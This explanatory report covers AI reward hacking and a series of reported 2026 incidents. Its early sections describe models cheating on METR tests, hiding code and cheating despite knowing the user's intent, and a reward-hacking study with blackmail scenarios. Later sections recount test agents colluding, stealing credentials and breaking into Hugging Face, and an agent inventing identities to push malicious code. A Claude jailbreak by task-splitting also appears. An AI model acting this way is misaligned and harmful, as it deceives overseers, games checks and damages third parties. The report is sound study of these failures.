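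By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unreliable. METR (2026) was trying to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model can complete half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests it had to pass.

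| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It also warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

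GPT-5.6 Sol received no reward for its score on METR's tests. METR explained in its 2025 post that cheating on such tests is evidence that a model learned to cheat during training, where a high score did bring a reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a conjecture about how this happens. If training rewards a model only for a correct final answer, guessing and checking always does at least as well as giving up, and an answer found by trying possibilities earns the same reward as one the model worked out.

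METR called the cheating it had seen by 2025 "relatively benign" because the resulting programs usually failed in ways that were easy to notice. A customer whose software does not work has wasted some money, but the same behaviour would matter more if a hospital used the program without checking it first.

### What models learn from cheating

Reward hacking might also teach a model to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although training had rewarded neither.

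Jose and Stastny tried to reproduce this with the openly available model Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so correct solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test questions and returning the expected answers. The instructions hinted at both tricks. The models that learned to cheat were soon doing so almost every time.

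The researchers then put the models in unrelated fictional situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misbehaviour. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes.

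A small change to the instructions largely prevented this. During training, the researchers told some models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same in both cases, so what the models learned depended on both the objective and the context in which they pursued it.

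Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the same idea before training. They had it read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved even worse than models that had not read the documents, so its stated opinions were a poor guide to how further training would change it.

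These results come from four or five training runs for each method, and another AI model judged whether the behaviour was bad. The researchers also built the loopholes and pointed them out, so the experiments show what a model can learn from cheating but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Another group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the permissive instructions in the models they tested, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

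### Adding terms to the objective

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that designers can add whatever is missing from the objective, and the water example shows that they need not get it exactly right. If they add the wetland to the proxy at half its proper weight, the system leaves the wetland 1.11 units and the true value is 5.27, which prevents almost 80 per cent of the loss.

But a rough correction may not be enough when there is a threshold. If the third good is drinking water and the villagers need one unit to survive, with a weight of 0.5 they get just enough, but with a weight of 0.4 they get only 0.74 units. The designers also have to know that the villagers exist. Adding terms to the objective works best when people can see the harm, have time to respond and can reverse it.

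Each term added to a reward function can also create a new loophole. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes this point about extra rewards that designers add to guide training. For example, a programming model that earns points for writing and passing its own tests can write tests that check nothing. Corrections are safer if people make them in response to what the system does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a reward function corrected through feedback can meet the standard in *Correlated Proxies*, so that optimising it does no worse than the reference behaviour.

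### Understanding what people meant

Pinker thought the idea of a brilliant machine that misunderstands its instructions was incoherent. This is a good objection to stories about machines that take every word literally, and modern models can usually identify what people want. For example, o3 has a concept of a race, which the boat-racing program lacked.

Yet a system can understand an instruction without following it. After o3 planned to cheat on the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR told it either not to cheat or to solve the problem as intended, but this barely helped, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions said the work would help scientists with real research, it cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

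Some of this may be less serious than it sounds. METR acknowledges that models may treat its tests as a game in which unusual solutions are allowed, and that o3 might have recognised that the research scenario was artificial. On some tasks, o3's answers consistently described its shortcuts as matching the user's intention. But o3 clearly had enough information to answer correctly on the graphics-chip task, so its cheating there wasn't a misunderstanding.

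A model that understands people's intentions is still easier to correct than one that does not. For instance, designers can use it to judge a second model's work and train the second model to avoid what the judge flags. The judge's approval then becomes a new proxy, and the second model may be able to get it by hiding its cheating better. METR cites experiments by OpenAI in which something like this happened.

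### Finding errors by testing

Testing catches many of these errors, including the boat's. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in time to avoid mistaking the model's score for its ability. In its 2026 report, METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have detected more dangerous tendencies.

In 2025, METR looked for cheating by an Anthropic model both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having an AI model read the records. Both methods found the same two cases, the AI reader alone found two more, and the score inspection alone found a fifth. Both methods may have missed other cases.

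Goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect, because a system may behave perfectly in every test that resembles its training. Testing the CoinRun agent on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would never have revealed its mistake. Once the researchers knew what to vary, they made the agent much better at pursuing the coin by placing it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirms the original failure and finds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them throughout the level.

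But the designers of a more complicated system may not know which feature corresponds to the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers might not have noticed that they needed to decide.

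Researchers are trying to predict such choices. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It describes a method for predicting an agent's later behaviour from its training, and the predictions fit the results well. If such methods worked for large language models, designers could look for a wrong goal before deployment.

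An undetected error can affect more of an agent's work in a long task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent whose learned objective is slightly wrong may carry the error into much of its later work before anyone notices. Designers can check a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, but the evidence that this works comes mostly from mathematics, where each step is right or wrong. Such checks may miss a wrong objective, because an agent pursuing one may take hundreds of steps that each look reasonable.

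If a future model cheats much less often in tests, its designers may have solved the problem, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR says such a result could make it more worried, because GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about how its testers were evaluating it, and OpenAI had reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. To tell which explanation is right, outside testers would need access to the company's internal systems, which they do not normally have before a model's release.

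## AI agents that did harm nobody ordered

A capable AI agent may do harm while it is being tested. Between January and July 2026, agents attacked real organisations and people while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing the agents' hacking ability. Developers run such tests to learn what a model could do for a criminal. The agent typically has to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret data called a "flag". The testers wanted the agents to attack only the targets they had supplied.

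### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. About 95 per cent of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

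Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software service and used it as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent came from the unsolved 198.

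*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in five days. Some agents reached the internet and found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents then joined an attack on the company.

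The break-in was serious, though far from catastrophic. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some private data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems.

The agents could have passed without doing this. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they only had to hand the flags in. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. Because the agents expected a penalty for that shortcut, they looked for others, much as the coffee robot locked the kitchen door once there was a penalty for touching the switch.

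### What the agents were after

Most evidence about the agents' aims comes from their written reasoning, the notes that such models produce before they act. These notes can show what an agent was working towards without showing that it felt anything.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 more broadly in credentials or shared infrastructure. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were trying to find the answers online. The two accounts overlap, since another agent's record might reveal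 both an answer and how the scorer had treated it.

Neither account suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents were a danger to Hugging Face even though they seem to have hated nobody, which some people say is true of all machines.

Ignorance does not explain the attack either, because many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether joining in was ethical. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

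A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but found none that did.

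Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with very different goals would gather resources and protect themselves. These agents did gather resources, including internet access and administrator rights, because such resources might help with the tasks. But many were willing to end their own runs. Some persuaded others to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might reveal something useful to the rest. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it could no longer pass because its record showed that it had seen the flag.

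We would expect this if survival mattered to the agent only as a means of passing the test, since an agent with a lasting urge to survive would have kept going. The readiness to help strangers probably came from training instead. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

There is also little sign that the agents' aims outlasted their tasks. One agent, which coordinated much of the cheating, apparently lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and its own task, although its record ends soon afterwards. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

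### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI could have prevented the attack at several points, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The company's own report gives the dates:

- *May.* Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the shared service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at around that time.
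- *27 June.* An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- *4 and 5 July.* The agents' heavy use made the service crash. Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it, shut it down and made repairs.
- *7 July.* The tests resumed. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why this mattered.
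- *19 and 20 July.* Another alert, about activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems, led staff to connect their agents with a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. The agents behind the last alert ran on a different internal model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator control. So an agent with no lasting aims can still leave behind something that makes later agents more dangerous.

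OpenAI had also rewarded this kind of behaviour during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating, and probing systems outside the task, became more common during training runs that helped produce the research model. Nobody meant to teach this, but the company had chosen the tasks and rewards.

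IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in monitoring and governance, which fits the weeks before the attack. OpenAI goes further and calls the agents' actions "misaligned behavior", meaning that they departed from what the company wanted. It attributes this behavior to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. OpenAI supplied the tasks and trained the agents to be persistent, so even by this explanation the behavior resulted partly from the company's own decisions.

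### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In September, the company added a fourth case from sessions that its first search had missed.

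Another company, Irregular, had built all four tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | How it reached a real target | What it did when the target looked real | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its practice target, then found someone else's machine | Treated the machine as part of the exercise | Changed settings and read one person's private information |
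| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The made-up target shared its name with a real company's website | Recognised that the company was real and carried on | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data |
| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package for its made-up target to install | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used a security firm's credentials |
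| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the practice one | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | Broke into one company's application |

The early version of Opus 4.6 appears the least intent on attack. It tried to quit eight times after making its task impossible, but a fault in the set-up kept it running, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. When Anthropic later questioned the model about the machine it had attacked, 79 per cent of its answers described the machine as built for the exercise. The rest described it as real but still part of the exercise.

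Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was simulated. To publish the package, it tried to get a phone number, looked for money to pay for one, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

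In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software through which a model acts). It saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. By September, it was also criticising the models. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the company blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when this could do harm.

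These judgements are compatible. A false instruction explains why the models first treated everything as a simulation, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a company was real. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked properly whether the machines were online, and neither watched the tests closely enough to notice the break-ins. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed them either.

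### Fake identities in a British test

AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar problem a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its staff set a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access for downloading tools and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

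In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

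The agent was apparently still trying to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it whether it could deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also went beyond their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI has not established when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

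AISI, which ran the test, says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, when doing so was reasonable, but did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Its general security monitoring detected what the agent had done only afterwards, but staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

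### Changing the people and changing the model

People who stress human control can make a strong case from these incidents. People chose to test hacking, switched off the filters, isolated the agents badly or not at all, and missed warnings. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had really been offline. LeCun said nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and in these tests people had removed safeguards on purpose.

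The other reading is that the agents made the harmful choice. No person told them to attack Hugging Face or to invent a false identity, and some did such things after writing that the actions were wrong or out of bounds. People had failed to prevent these actions, but that doesn't explain why the agents took them.

One way to test these readings is to keep the people the same and change the system. AISI came close to doing this when it gave the same challenge to several models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The testers and their mistakes were much the same throughout, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal.

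However, the comparison is rough. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. A weaker model may also have misbehaved less only because it lacked the skill to do more. Opus 4.7 carried on where Anthropic's internal research model stopped, which supports the same conclusion, but this is even weaker evidence because the two models were doing different tests.

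OpenAI instead changed the set-up around a model. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model had the instructions and software that customers normally get. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but they suggest that people can prevent much of this behaviour without a better model.

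The set-up and the model can both be causes of harm. Hugging Face would have been safe from those agents if OpenAI had sealed the test properly, or if the agents had given up on impossible tasks. A developer who fixed only one of the two causes would be relying on that fix never to fail.

The distinction between malice and negligence explains why people can talk past each other here. No evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular or AISI wished harm on the victims, so all these cases count as harm, or attempted harm, without malice. But the people were not equally careless:

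- *OpenAI* knew by 5 July that its test environment had been compromised, and resumed testing two days later. Its repairs suggest that it took the problem seriously, which looks more like negligence than recklessness. The decision in June to let a run continue is harder to defend.
- *Anthropic and Irregular* each failed to make a check that would have shown that the machines were online.
- *AISI* knew about the internet access and had a reason for it, but relied on an outdated view of what the agents would do with it.

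A court might judge them differently. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of such an attack files a criminal complaint.

Anthropic uses the word "reckless" to describe how a model behaves, but that doesn't excuse the company. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

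The incidents support the view that human carelessness adds to the danger, but they also show that AI agents can cause harm nobody wanted. Even perfect screening of staff for bad intentions would not have prevented any of them.

### How often agents do this

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times as often. Much of the gap may exist because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins at real organisations, across many different tests, while AISI also counted failed attempts, in one difficult challenge with open internet access.

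Neither figure measures how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use. All these agents had orders to hack something, and they worked without the usual filters. An agent asked to book a train ticket has much less reason to break into a company. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real, but they "do not establish an industry pattern", as the law firm Lowenstein put it after Anthropic's first announcement.

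More cases may have happened than are publicly known. Anthropic found its break-ins only because another company's incident prompted it to look. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public.

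### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each wrote the main account of their own failure, and it is unclear which way this would bias the accounts. A company may prefer to blame a faulty setting, which it can easily fix, but it may also be glad for people to know how capable its model is. Kolochenko warned AI companies against using such incidents for marketing.

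Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the most detailed outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers and received the records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any important removals. They could not question the research model that had done most of the damage. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training.

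Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent gave harmful code an innocent label, and the model failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated scorers, therefore depends partly on the model's unreliable reading of the records.

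In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would get the same system access as employees for safety reviews. AISI also plans an outside review by METR.

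Two other METR reviews from that autumn concern Anthropic's wider risk report, which came out in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, drew on much more private data and covers the risk that AI will speed up its own development. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

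## How much harm comes with and without malice

People use AI systems to cause harm on purpose, and the systems also cause harm that nobody intended. How much effort each problem deserves depends partly on its size, but nobody has a full count of either kind of harm. The available figures come from lists of possible risks, collections of news reports and surveys of experts, none of which measures harm directly.

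### Counting descriptions of risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects descriptions of AI risks from published lists. By March 2026, it contained 1,725 descriptions from 74 documents, of which 1,480 were detailed enough to classify by cause. The documents presented an AI system as the cause of 42 per cent of these risks and people as the cause of 38 per cent. The rest were unclear or involved both. Intended and unintended risks each made up 35 per cent, and the other 30 per cent were unclear.

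Combining the two classifications gives these approximate percentages, which are slightly too low because the published table leaves out the smallest groups:

| Presented cause | Intended | Unintended | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| AI system | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Both or unclear | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The two largest groups of risk descriptions, people doing harm on purpose and AI systems doing harm by accident, are almost the same size. However, a risk that many authors describe can be counted many times. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was, and usually only one person classified each description. They also use "intentional" for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which can include harm without malice, such as when a company expects its software to put people out of work but has no wish to hurt them.

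They suggest regulators could address the human causes with training requirements and the AI causes with technical standards. That division seems too neat, because they also say many risks come from people and machines interacting. For example, more training would not have given the Uber safety driver an earlier alert.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither. Unintentional incidents make up 57 per cent of these 988, but the full collection has more than 1,600 reports, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to find incidents and hazards in the international news and lists over 17,000 of them.

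The MIT AI Risk Repository website, which uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, shows that the share of intentional incidents rose between 2021 and 2025. The share involving fraud and scams grew, while the share involving unreliable or insufficiently capable systems shrank. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices.

These trends do not show that AI systems have become more reliable, because the share of failures also falls when fraud grows and the number of failures stays the same.

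News reports also reveal some harms more readily than others. A politician who appears in a faked video will probably hear about it and complain, but someone who is denied a loan because of a software error may never learn why. Reporters may lose interest in a kind of harm once it becomes common. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, which could mean that there were fewer cases or only that fewer made the news. Simon Mylius, who developed a tool for sorting the incidents, is working with others on ways to interpret such noisy data using methods from disease surveillance.

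*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users report too little. It attributes many incidents to organisations' poor decisions and failure to follow the law. A count that sorts incidents only by whether a person or a machine caused them would not show this carelessness.

Rowe and colleagues looked for harms that incident databases miss. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it identified about 575,000 as describing harm from AI or serious anxiety about it. The complaints included AI agents that exposed private data, employers who introduced AI too early, and grief when a company withdrew an AI companion. Most of these harms can occur without malice. But the researchers chose the forums where such posts were most common, and Reddit's users are disproportionately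 young, male and American. When they checked 50 of the selected posts, about 15 did not fit. The posts show that many unintended harms never become news, but they do not measure how often such harms happen.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

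Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of over 100 billion dollars or the global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

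| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Does it require intended harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% | No |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | No |
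| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |

The experts thought deliberate attacks somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI with the wrong goals. The gap of about four percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest figure, fits neither category because it covers abilities such as deception and hacking, which could cause mass harm through misuse, conflicting goals or an accident.

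When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other concern. Concentration of power was second, at 23.5 per cent.

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The experts also answered before the AI agent break-ins of 2026, which might have changed their view of accidents. Their answers are stronger evidence that neither kind of risk is negligible than they are of exactly how large each risk is.

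### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis provide much better measurements. They drive millions of miles among the public, have no driver who could be malicious or inattentive, and can be compared with human drivers. Most of the data come from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. Waymo's staff can remotely advise a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed, but they do not normally steer it.

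Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that over 7.1 million driverless miles, the company's taxis were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, both still unresolved, while human drivers would have been expected to have 26. Waymo's figures to June 2025, which cover 96 million miles, show 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

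At the rates in the first study, switching 100 million miles of driving from humans to autonomous vehicles would cut injury crashes from 280 to 60. Nobody would have wanted those 60 crashes, so they are harm without malice, but in this case that harm is much smaller than the human harm it replaces.

There are several reasons to treat the comparison with caution:

- *Waymo's interest.* Waymo's own employees carried out or took part in all three analyses. Outsiders can check many of the crashes against reports that American regulators require, but depend on the company for much of the data on mileage.
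- *Unreported crashes.* Drivers often don't tell the police about a minor collision, whereas Waymo has to report even small ones. The researchers correct for this, but the correction is an estimate.
- *Unlike conditions.* Waymo began in a few mostly warm cities and kept its passengers off motorways for most of this period. Its researchers chose human data from similar places and roads, but could not match every condition.
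- *The choice of human.* The average driver is sometimes drunk or in an old car. Swiss Re also made a comparison with recent models that had driver-assistance technology, and Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.
- *Few deaths.* American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. We would expect only about one in the distance Waymo had covered by June 2025, so the figures tell us little about deaths.

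The results also do not apply to every driverless car. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, another company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but the software had not detected where she was. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business the following year.

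Waymo's cars have faults too. In May 2025, the company recalled the software in 1,212 cars after some hit gates and chains. In December, it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such cases, some of them after Waymo changed the software to prevent this. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour. It estimated an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Federal regulators opened an investigation.

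A taxi that is safer on average can therefore be more dangerous in particular situations, such as near a school bus. Simpson and Müller's objection to making some people less safe for the benefit of others would apply if children bore more of the risk. But regulators, schools and passengers noticed these faults because they could see what the cars were doing, and the company could then correct the whole fleet. We cannot infer from Waymo's record whether autonomous weapons are safer than soldiers.

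### People directing an AI spy

The harm was deliberate in the intrusion that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic said that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

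People chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude its instructions. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers got round this by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

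The danger started with the people. Much of the same work would have been useful if they had wanted to do honest security testing. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the danger started with the agents, which chose a victim that their controllers had not wanted to attack.

Claude's mistakes also protected some targets. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A more accurate Claude would have helped the attackers more. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account, and the company had an interest in showing that it could detect such attacks.

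### Is an obedient machine more dangerous?

The espionage case supports the argument that an AI system can be dangerous because it obeys its user, whereas the usual worry is that it won't. A system that always did what its user wanted would be as useful to a criminal or a dictator as to anyone else. Criminals and dictators have always needed human helpers, who may refuse an order, warn the victims or run away, and a perfectly obedient machine would do none of these things.

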